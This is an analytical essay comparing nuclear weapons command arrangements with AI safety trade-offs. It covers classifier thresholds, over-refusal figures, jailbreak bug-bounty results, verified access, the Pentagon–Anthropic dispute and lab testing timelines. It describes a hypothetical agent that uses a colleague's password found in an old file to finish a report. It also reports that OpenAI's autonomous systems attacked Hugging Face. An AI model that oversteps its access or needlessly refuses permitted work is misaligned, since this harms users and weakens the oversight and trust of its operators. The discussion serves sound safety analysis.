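| In peacetime | The United States in the Cold War, British submarines | A small risk of misuse that builds up over the years | Known arrangements |
| Early in a crisis | Pakistan, North Korea | Controls loosen suddenly when people are under great stress | Narang's hypothesis |
| In the middle of a war | Israel in 1973, South Africa's plans in the 1980s | The state waits too long to get help from an ally | Historical accounts, some of them disputed |
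| Late in a war | China | An attack disables the force before leaders release it | Public reports up to 2019 |

The peacetime group gave crews the ability to fire because it trusted its people and procedures. Until the 1990s, for example, American submarine crews could launch after losing contact with the president. A government might also delegate in peacetime because it expects its command system to collapse as soon as fighting starts. Narang doubts that any state does this now, but thinks Pakistan may have done so briefly after its 1998 nuclear tests and during the Kargil War with India.

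In peacetime, Pakistan appears to store its weapons in parts under central control. Narang expects that if the Indian army mobilised, Pakistan would assemble warheads for the Nasr, a short-range missile meant for use against advancing troops, and prepare the batteries to move towards the front. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, has suggested that these batteries must still be able to fire if communications fail. Pakistan might then have ten red lines instead of one, because each brigadier with a battery would have to judge for himself whether the state was about to fall. This account is inference, and it is unclear which physical controls, if any, remain on a Nasr missile once it leaves storage.

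Delegating only in a crisis shortens the period of risk. If the five people in the earlier example could fire only during a ten-day crisis, and their risk were spread evenly over the year, the chance of unauthorised use would fall from 5 in 10,000 to about 1 in 73,000. But if the daily risk were 36 times higher in a crisis, those ten days would carry about as much risk as a full year of delegation in calm conditions. Arceneaux adds that delegating during a crisis can make it worse, because an enemy may mistake the change for preparation to attack.

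Israel and South Africa wanted to use their weapons to get the United States to intervene. South Africa planned to reveal or test one of its six bombs if it was losing a war. Such a signal might require only a few technicians or one aircrew, so Narang doubts that Israel gave its forces any real ability to fire in 1973.

Narang concluded in 2019 that China's land-based missile units would not gain the ability to fire until they received the order to launch, possibly after a nuclear attack on China. That description is becoming outdated, because China may now keep some warheads on missiles in peacetime. If a missile already carries its warhead, leaders need another barrier, such as a code, to keep the same control.

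Arceneaux puts Russia in the early-crisis group and writes that it keeps warheads off its ballistic missiles in peacetime. This is hard to reconcile with the Stockholm institute's estimate that Russia has many missile warheads on high alert, so his description probably fits Russia's shorter-range weapons better. A state can have different arrangements for different weapons. Narang also notes this of India, which might control its land missiles tightly while a submarine crew gains the ability to fire when it leaves port.

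### Eisenhower's advance instructions

President Eisenhower began predelegation in the mid-1950s with weapons for defending American airspace. He approved a broader authorisation in May 1957, and his officials spent more than two years turning it into detailed instructions. The recipients included the heads of Strategic Air Command (SAC) and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, summarised the rules, which had changed little since 1959. The National Security Archive describes what they allowed.

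| Situation | What a senior commander could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers are approaching the United States, or submarines are about to launch missiles at it | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or at sea, without consulting the president |
| Soviet forces attack American forces abroad, and the president is out of reach or only emergency action can avert catastrophic defeat | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory unless the United States is also under attack |
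| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States, and the president is out of reach | The head of SAC could order an attack on Soviet territory |

In the last two situations, a commander first had to "make every effort" to consult the president, as far as he could while preserving his command. That condition gave a commander who was about to lose his forces a reason to act alone.

Eisenhower worried about commanders assuming the authority to use nuclear weapons "through accident or misinformation", according to Burr's *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001). His advance permission lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a successor. He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. These commanders could not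 pass the authority to lower commanders without the president's specific approval.

The instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Soviet tanks overwhelmed those forces in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but NATO planned to use nuclear weapons early in a major European war.

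Secrecy probably made predelegation less useful as a deterrent, because an enemy considering an attack on Washington could not be sure that the commanders had these orders. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that allies who learned of the orders might restrict the use of American weapons or even expel American forces. In the 1964 election campaign, Johnson publicly denied that any such authority existed. Historians first wrote about the orders in the early 1980s.

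*U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reports that by 1968 the orders, code-named Furtherance, called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if an attack came and the president was dead or missing. The orders applied even to a conventional or accidental attack, regardless of which country was responsible. Walt Rostow, then Johnson's national security adviser, called the situation "dangerous". That October, Johnson approved changes that allowed a more limited response, including against just one of the two countries. The old orders made retaliation more certain, but following them could have killed millions of people in a country that had not attacked.

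### British letters of last resort

A British prime minister makes a similar decision in advance, but for only one part of the command chain. Each new prime minister handwrites identical letters to the captains of Britain's four missile submarines. Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse* reports that each letter is kept in a safe inside another safe. A captain would open it only if an attack appeared to have destroyed the government.

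According to the historian Peter Hennessy, quoted by The London Economic, the prime minister typically has four options:

- retaliate
- do not retaliate
- put the submarine under the command of an ally, usually the United States or Australia
- leave the decision to the captain

British submarines have no coded locks, so their crews can fire regardless of what the letter says. If the letter forbids retaliation, the force remains physically fail-deadly, but its crews have orders not to fire. The last option goes further than Eisenhower's instructions because it leaves one captain to decide whether retaliation would serve any purpose after his country's destruction.

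A submarine could also lose contact because of a fault, so the crew has to establish that the government is gone. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* says the crew would listen for several levels of naval and defence command and for new broadcasts on BBC Radio 4. The captain would then wait, reportedly for a few days. A submarine can wait because it is hard to find.

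When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened. An enemy therefore cannot find out whether any prime minister chose to retaliate, and has to plan for the possibility. This secrecy supports deterrence because the British government openly says that the letters exist and hides only their contents, whereas the secrecy around Eisenhower's instructions weakened deterrence.

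### Perimeter and the question of how automatic it was

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often nicknamed the "Dead Hand", to make sure that it could retaliate after an attack had killed its leaders. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe how it worked, drawing on interviews with former Soviet officers. The accounts differ, but the main steps were these:

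1. During a crisis, someone in authority activated the system.
2. Sensors measured light, radiation, ground shocks and air pressure to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system checked its communications with the General Staff, the top military command.
4. If no order to stop arrived within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system gave launch authority to duty officers in a deep bunker.
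5. The officers could then launch special rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to missiles in their silos.

On this account, computers and sensors determined who received authority to launch, but people made the final decision. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who spent his career on nuclear command systems, visited the bunkers in the early 1980s. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that a handful of duty officers there might have had to decide whether to launch. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* puts the number at three and says the system entered service in 1985.

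Some former Soviet officials said that their country had studied and perhaps developed a dead hand, but never put it into service. They may have meant a fully automatic version with no duty officers, since several other sources confirm that Perimeter was active. The evidence therefore favours a semi-automatic system, but we can't tell from it how free the officers would have felt to refuse. If their instruments showed nuclear explosions and they had no word from the General Staff, they might have felt that the decision was already made.

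The conditions for releasing authority reduced the risk of a mistake but did not remove it. A single accidental explosion could have met all of them if it had cut communications with the General Staff during a crisis.

Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret from the United States, which makes little sense if they meant it to deter an American attack. Yarynich thought the secrecy was "utter stupidity". But WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* article in which he and another former insider also say that its designers wanted to restrain their own side. If Soviet leaders knew that retaliation was certain even after their deaths, they had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Perimeter was fail-deadly by design, but it may have made a mistaken launch less likely by making it safer to wait.

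### Which states would automate

Horowitz and colleagues apply the always/never dilemma to automation, arguing that the more a state fears losing its ability to retaliate, the more risk it will accept from automated systems. A state with secure forces, such as the United States, gains little from extra speed and has good reason to avoid new kinds of accident. A weaker state may want computers to detect an attack faster, choose targets or help launch its missiles. A government that fears a coup might also automate so that only a few trusted people control the weapons.

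They mostly use "automation" to mean programs that follow rules written by people. Nuclear forces have used such programs for decades. Machine learning systems, which find patterns in data, involve the same choice between speed and control, but their conclusions are harder to explain.

The Soviet case fits the argument, but the American one shows that fear alone does not lead to automation. American leaders also feared a surprise attack on Washington, but they responded by giving authority to generals. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, attributes the difference to trust. The Soviet Union had no clear system of succession, and its civilian leaders distrusted the military, so it built what he calls an "algorithmic form of pre-delegation". Long suggests that a leader in a similar position might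 want an AI copy of his judgement to succeed him, though nobody knows whether such a copy is possible.

A state's fears also affect how it sets its warning systems. Horowitz and colleagues report that American officials worry most about a false alarm, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack, so China may be more willing to accept false alarms.

### Promises to keep humans in control

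On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed, in a non-binding statement, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026).

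Biden and Xi promised human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A 2022 American policy goes further and requires human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, which seems to include assessing a warning. Britain and France have made similar commitments, but not every nuclear state has.

Other countries cannot easily check whether a government is keeping its promise. Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that satellites can see a missile silo but not the purpose of a computer program. Even an inspector with access to the computer would have to examine the code actually running on it, and the government could disguise what that code was for.

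### Whether leaders would give up the decision

AI Frontiers argues that these promises were easy to make because no leader would hand over such a decision. Politicians are confident in their own judgement, and an elected leader who proposed giving a machine control over nuclear war would face a public outcry. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. The Chinese military published more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, and none concerned nuclear decisions. Armed forces also need AI less in nuclear war, where most targets are large and chosen in advance, than in conventional fighting against thousands of moving targets.

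This argument is strong for leaders who are alive and in contact with their forces, although published requests might not reveal a highly secret project. It is weaker for the situation Perimeter was designed for, because a leader who sets up a system to act after his death gives up no power while he is alive.

A leader who keeps the decision can also make it badly because of flawed information. Lin imagines an automated chain that starts with satellites and radars and ends with a confident recommendation to the president, who would make the decision knowing only what the system reported. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, adds that leaders may not realise that AI has shaped their briefing. For example, an intelligence analyst might use AI for an unrelated task, and the result might later end up in a nuclear assessment.

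People also tend to trust an automated system even when there are signs that it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. In flight simulators, participants with very good but imperfect automated aids made more mistakes than those without them. In 2003, American crews using Patriot air defence missiles had the final say over firing, but they shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq after trusting incorrect signals from their automated radar systems.

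During the Cold War, Soviet leaders relied on a flawed KGB computer program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and warn when a pre-emptive strike might be necessary. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched their leaders' fears of an attack. The leaders never gave VRYAN the power to launch anything, but Horowitz and colleagues conclude that its results reinforced those fears, including around a NATO exercise in 1983.

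That same year, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, did not trust his warning system. It reported five American missiles with the highest level of confidence, and his screen showed the word "launch". Petrov thought the chance of a real attack was about even and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected flashes of light, and the computer had interpreted them as launches. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that operators could question the interpretation more easily if the system showed them the measurement itself ("flash"), though they would also take longer to assess it.

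Lin thinks an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack. This depends on which data it received. A system given only the simulated attack data would probably have classified the attack as real, but one connected directly to the satellites and radars could have found, as the officers on duty did, that those sensors had detected nothing.

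AI Frontiers accepts much of this reply. It predicts that AI will increase the danger of war through arms races, misjudgement and faster weapons, even if people make every nuclear decision.

### A numerical limit on accidental launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want governments to judge command systems by their risk instead of by whether a human takes part. They suggest keeping the chance of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year. They borrow the approach from nuclear power regulation. In 1986 the American regulator said that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation.

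Under their method, analysts list everything that could start an accident and then estimate the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose an AI warning system reports a false attack once every ten years, and other equipment misses the error 1 time in 100. Operators then miss it 1 time in 100, and leaders launch 1 time in 100. The risk is:

*0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million a year*

If the operators trusted the AI system so much that they missed half of its errors, the risk would rise fiftyfold, to 1 in 200,000 a year, even though the same people would still be in the loop.

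About 80 years without an accidental launch is too short a record to confirm such a limit. At 95% confidence, it rules out only a constant risk above roughly 4% a year. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of the risk of a mistaken launch by the United States or Russia is 0.9% a year, which is 90,000 times the proposed limit. If that estimate is even roughly right, existing command systems already exceed the limit without AI.

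Saltini and Pan acknowledge that governments may be unable to calculate the risk with confidence, or may find even its lowest achievable level unacceptable. They think trying to calculate it would still be useful, because it would show that a promise of human control is not enough. Their broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, may be easier to apply, because analysts could compare a command system with and without a particular AI tool even if they disagreed about the total risk.

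Some tools might pass that comparison because they help leaders stay in contact with their forces. Long suggests using AI to reroute orders after an attack damages the communications network, and Horowitz and colleagues suggest networks that repair themselves. A government confident that its orders would get through would have less reason to give commanders advance permission to fire or to build another Perimeter.

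## AI models that must help on request and never do serious harm

Companies that sell AI models face two demands much like those placed on nuclear weapons. A model should answer every legitimate request, including a biologist's question about how a virus infects cells. It should also never give serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. If it refuses the biologist's question, it fails to meet the "always" demand, which is known as over-refusal.

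A nuclear launch order carries a code that shows it is genuine, but a request to a chatbot usually comes with no such proof. Nobody has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, so an unreliable weapon could go unnoticed for decades, whereas users constantly test a popular model's helpfulness and complain when it refuses. Dangerous requests are rare, and the developer may never learn that the model answered one.

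*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes several layers of protection. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, use filters to monitor conversations, or control who may use the model.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is the closest equivalent to storing an early atomic bomb without its nuclear capsule. But much of biology is useful for both medicine and weapons, and the Forum warns that removing all such material would "severely degrade model usefulness". A model may also infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. Developers therefore rely more on protections that leave the knowledge in place and control its use.

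### How a filter's threshold works

The filter is usually a second AI model, called a classifier. It scores how likely a request, or the answer the main model is writing, is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system refuses the request or cuts off the answer. Dangerous requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, so a medical student's question about a toxin may score as high as a poisoner's.

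Suppose a million requests reach a model, ten of them are dangerous, and a filter scores each request from 0 to 100.

| Threshold | Legitimate requests refused | Dangerous requests stopped | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 50 | 4 | 6 |
| 80 | 500 | 7 | 3 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 9 | 1 |
| 20 | 50,000 | 10 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 blocks two more dangerous requests and 4,500 more legitimate ones, or 2,250 legitimate requests for each dangerous one. Lowering it again to 20 blocks one more dangerous request and another 45,000 legitimate ones. Each step is worth taking only if answering one dangerous request would do more harm than refusing that many legitimate ones. Neither step would make sense for requests for help with cheating on homework, but both might for requests for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

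Dangerous requests are so rare that most refusals are mistakes at every threshold. At a threshold of 50, only 9 of the 5,009 refused requests are dangerous, or about 1 in 560. Unlike a president facing a missile warning, a filter can act on such weak evidence, because a mistaken refusal usually only leaves someone without an answer.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. To reduce both, engineers have to build a filter that better separates legitimate requests from dangerous ones. Such a filter might refuse 500 legitimate requests and stop nine dangerous ones instead of seven.

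### What Anthropic's filters cost

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published detailed measurements of this trade-off. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters trained from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. An AI model wrote example requests and answers for each kind, and the filters learned from these. One filter checked the user's request, and another scored the answer as Claude wrote it and could stop it partway through.

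The filters were meant to resist jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, are the most worrying because someone without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions to make a weapon.

The first version of the filter strongly favored "never" over "always". Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and no submission got adequately detailed answers to all ten. But the filter would also have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

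For the second version, which covered chemical weapons, the team greatly expanded the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. They chose the settings that blocked the most jailbreaks while keeping extra refusals within fixed limits, such as under half a percentage point on one set of real conversations. This rule has the same form as the Pentagon's 1984 directive, so whoever set the limits on refusals also largely decided how safe the filter could be.

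In automated tests, the second version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The refusal figure is imprecise, because 0.38% of the 5,000 conversations sampled is only 19. Refusals also rose more for questions about chemistry, so the increase most affected people with a legitimate interest in the subject.

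### A filter that improved on several measures

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a series of new designs. The first had the classifier read each answer together with the request that led to it, since an answer can look harmless on its own. This made the filter stronger but required more compute. The next added an initial check that used little compute, screened every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive classifier.

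In the final design, the first check is a "probe", a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity. The main model already computes that activity to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe can be oversensitive because an exchange it flags goes to a second classifier instead of being refused immediately. Out of a million requests, the probe would flag about 55,000, and the system would refuse about 500.

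| Design | Computing cost, compared with the older filter | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filter | 100% | 18.7 | 730 |
| Request and answer read together | 150% | 8.9 | 380 |
| Cheap check added | 28% | 8.8 | 360 |
| Probe as the first check | 3.5% | 5.1 | 500 |

The final design did better than the older filter on all three measures, so the improvement did not come from moving a threshold. It still refused more ordinary requests than the two intermediate designs, but the engineers accepted this because it was far cheaper and probably stronger.

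In the table, the refusal rate falls from 0.073% to 0.05%. The paper also compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but that comparison exaggerates the progress because the two figures come from different filters and samples.

The evidence that the final design is stronger is also limited. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the older filter's rate, they would have found three or four on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence of improvement is better for the three newer designs combined, which had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older filter.

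Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, even though they had learned from the same examples. Part of the gain came from this independence. Two separate classifiers agreed with each other more, so combining them helped less. Whether two switches or two warning sensors are better than one also depends on how independently they fail.

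None of these filters is perfect. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version without the probe, though only with substantial effort. An imperfect filter can still obstruct a long project. If a weapon required ten correct answers and an attacker had a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model but stress that it is only an illustration. The model assumes that the steps are independent, and a patient attacker could try again or find some answers elsewhere.

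The 0.05% figure comes from a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. Anthropic has since released more capable models. A stronger model could give a weapon-maker more help, so its developer has a reason to set a stricter threshold. That would raise the refusal rate again unless the filter also improved.

### Verified access for specialists

In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, found that the model was refusing some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and with other companies to adjust the agency's access, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the government.

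A better filter might not have solved this problem, because a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker can ask the same question in the same words. Nuclear engineers faced a similar limit with strong links, which cannot check whether a weapon's use is authorized, so they used coded locks for that. Verified access serves the same purpose for AI models. The developer checks who a user is and why they need the information, then relaxes the filter for that user.

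Suppose 200 of the 500 legitimate requests refused at a threshold of 80 came from scientists whom the developer could verify. Relaxing the filter for them would reduce mistaken refusals to 300 without loosening it for anyone else. But verification depends on the same assumptions as screening the crews who handle nuclear weapons. A verified scientist may have bad intentions, or someone may steal the scientist's account.

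By mid-2026, developers were using verified access mainly for cybersecurity, where the same skills can repair a system or break into it. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber serves vetted security specialists, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations its Mythos model to find flaws in their own systems. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for these access tiers but objects that each company sets its own, without shared public criteria or a clear way to appeal.

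Access controls can also cut off far more people than intended. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a disagreement about a possible jailbreak. The order covered the company's foreign employees. RUSI reports that Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid difficulties in complying.

### Agents that must finish a task and stop on command

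An agent is an AI model that takes actions, such as running programs or changing files, and may work for hours without supervision. Its users want it to finish the job, but also to stop when told and to respect limits on what it may do. Suppose a manager asks an agent to prepare a sales report by morning. The agent does not have permission to open one of the databases it needs, but it finds a colleague's password in an old file. Using the password would let it finish the report.

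In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft puts human control before capability, autonomy and task completion, and requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The draft fits the company's earlier stated aims. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wanted systems that were "subordinate, controllable" and designed to serve human interests.

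The draft reverses the order of priorities in the Pentagon's 1984 directive. An agent following it has to solve this problem:

*choose the most useful action among those that keep people in control*

No action is useful enough to make up for even a small loss of control. This spares the agent from judging whether an exception is worthwhile, when it might judge wrongly or a user might talk it into one. But people write bad rules, and an agent that always obeys them will sometimes fail a task that its user would gladly have let it finish.

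The agent can reduce that loss by telling the manager about the obstacle and asking for permission. If the manager is awake, the report is a few minutes late; otherwise the agent has to wait, as a fail-safe force does when it loses contact with its leaders.

Stopping an agent can also cause damage. If someone halts it halfway through moving a company's customer records, some records may be in the old system and some in the new. The agent could instead copy everything first and delete the originals only after checking the copies. Like a weak link, this precaution makes failure harmless, so the user could stop the agent at any moment without losing a record.

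Microsoft has not yet trained models on the draft code, so there is no evidence of how well it works. A revised version is due to guide development from 2027. Even then, a model would have to recognise that it was working around a rule. Denying the agent access to the password would be a stronger protection than telling the agent not to use it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide how the military uses a model, which in nuclear terms is a dispute over use control. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

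In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract that allowed all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible.

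The government held that elected leaders and the military decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made the practical case for this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), writing that a supplier of essential AI creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

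On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon applied the label.

Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He also said the company's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. Such a call would work much like a code that a crew must receive before it can fire. Generals once objected to locks on nuclear weapons because the code might not get through, and the same objection could be made to the call.

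But Anthropic had no lock on the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not alter or shut down Claude once it was running on military systems, and could not see what the military asked it. The two limits existed only in the contract, which forbade those uses but left the Pentagon able to try them.

The fear of a sudden shutdown was therefore a weak argument, but the Pentagon had a better one about future versions. The military cannot keep an old model forever, and Anthropic could train a replacement to refuse certain military tasks. The Pentagon tests new models before using them, but, as with nuclear weapons, even thousands of tests cannot rule out rare behaviour.

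But this argument applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether it could trust the company.

### Where the law stands

Two courts reached opposite results, partly because they were applying different laws.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
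|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by "any person" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Result | Set aside the designation and found unlawful retaliation for the company's speech | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

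Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the appeals court's reasoning. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon needs new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The court therefore accepted the developer's influence over its model as a security risk. On this reading, a safeguard that a developer trains into a model could count as a risk if it blocks something the military wants to do.

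Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deliberate subversion and deception, but not a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

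The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon can therefore exclude Claude under the 2018 law, even though the California court set aside the other designation. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

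Anthropic wanted to limit the customer's choices based on its own judgement of what Claude could safely do. The nuclear laboratories never claimed a comparable role. Sandia's engineers built the coded locks but had no say in how the military used the weapons. The case for such limits is strongest where the developer knows more than the customer, as it may about Claude's reliability in combat. It is weaker for surveillance, where the main question is what a government should be allowed to do.

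### Whether unsafe agents can always achieve more

Some people who think about AI safety see this tension as general. They argue that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, another agent could achieve more of it unsafely.

Part of the claim is simple logic. Safe agents are a subset of all possible agents, so the best agent overall must do at least as well as the best safe one:

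*best result from any agent ≥ best result from a safe agent*

An unsafe agent does better than a safe one whenever a safety limit rules out something useful. For example, an agent that would use a colleague's password will finish more sales reports than one that wouldn't. More capable agents can find more of these shortcuts, so the gap may grow as models improve.

But the claim is about the best agents that could exist, and developers have to work with the ones they can build. Suppose the best safe agent today scores 70 out of 100 on some goal and the best unsafe one scores 90. If a new technique raises the safe agent's score to 85, the claim is still true, but choosing the safe agent now means giving up 5 points instead of 20. Anthropic's newer filters are an example. An unfiltered model still answers more requests than a filtered one, but the difference is now a small fraction of 1%.

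The claim also leaves out any damage the agent does while pursuing the goal. If the unsafe agent had a 10% chance of causing an accident as bad as losing 1,000 points, its average result would be 90 − 100, or −10. A developer who had to pay for the accident would choose the safe agent, but one who expected other people to bear the damage might not.

Some safety work also makes a model more useful. One example is training models to follow people's intentions more reliably, since an agent that misunderstands its instructions is both more dangerous and less helpful. Data filtering, by contrast, can make a model less useful by removing knowledge that doctors and scientists need.

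Whether a filter helps or hinders legitimate users depends on whether the developer would have released the model without it. Sharma and colleagues built their filters so that developers could widely release models with advanced scientific abilities. If a developer would otherwise keep such a model to itself, the filter makes the model available to millions of people, with a few mistaken refusals. If the developer would release it anyway, the filter may still prevent serious harm, but for legitimate users it only adds refusals and cost.

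## Deadlines and safety work inside AI companies

Filters and other safeguards take time to build and test, and an AI company earns nothing from a model while it waits for them. A rival may also release its model first. The company therefore has strong reasons to hurry, and it usually decides for itself whether its model is safe enough to use.

### From training to release

OpenAI's Astra illustrates the main steps in developing an AI model. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and the training strengthens the behavior that earned a high score. The company's staff can use a model before its public release.

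In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was developing Astra, the company's autonomous AI systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by first pausing research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

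By then, the company also suspected that Astra was unusually dangerous. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to reach this level. The company requires safeguards for such models during development as well as at release. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, to customers in mid-November.

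In this case OpenAI put safety ahead of research speed, at what it called "great cost". But the pause followed an attack on another company, and OpenAI itself chose what to stop and for how long.

At an AI company, researchers want a new model because it can speed up their work, and sales staff want it because it earns money. Safety staff test it and advise on whether to go ahead. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject that advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the final decision to the chief executive and a designated safety official, who then inform the board. Both arrangements leave much of the decision with people who are also responsible for the company's revenue.

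Outsiders can find it hard to tell how much influence a company's safety staff have. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### How long testers had

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had planned the launch party before knowing the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

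In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. One person who tested GPT-4 said testers had six months, while some testers of the later model o3 had less than a week. OpenAI said automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. The Decoder noted that the company updated its safety framework shortly after these reports.

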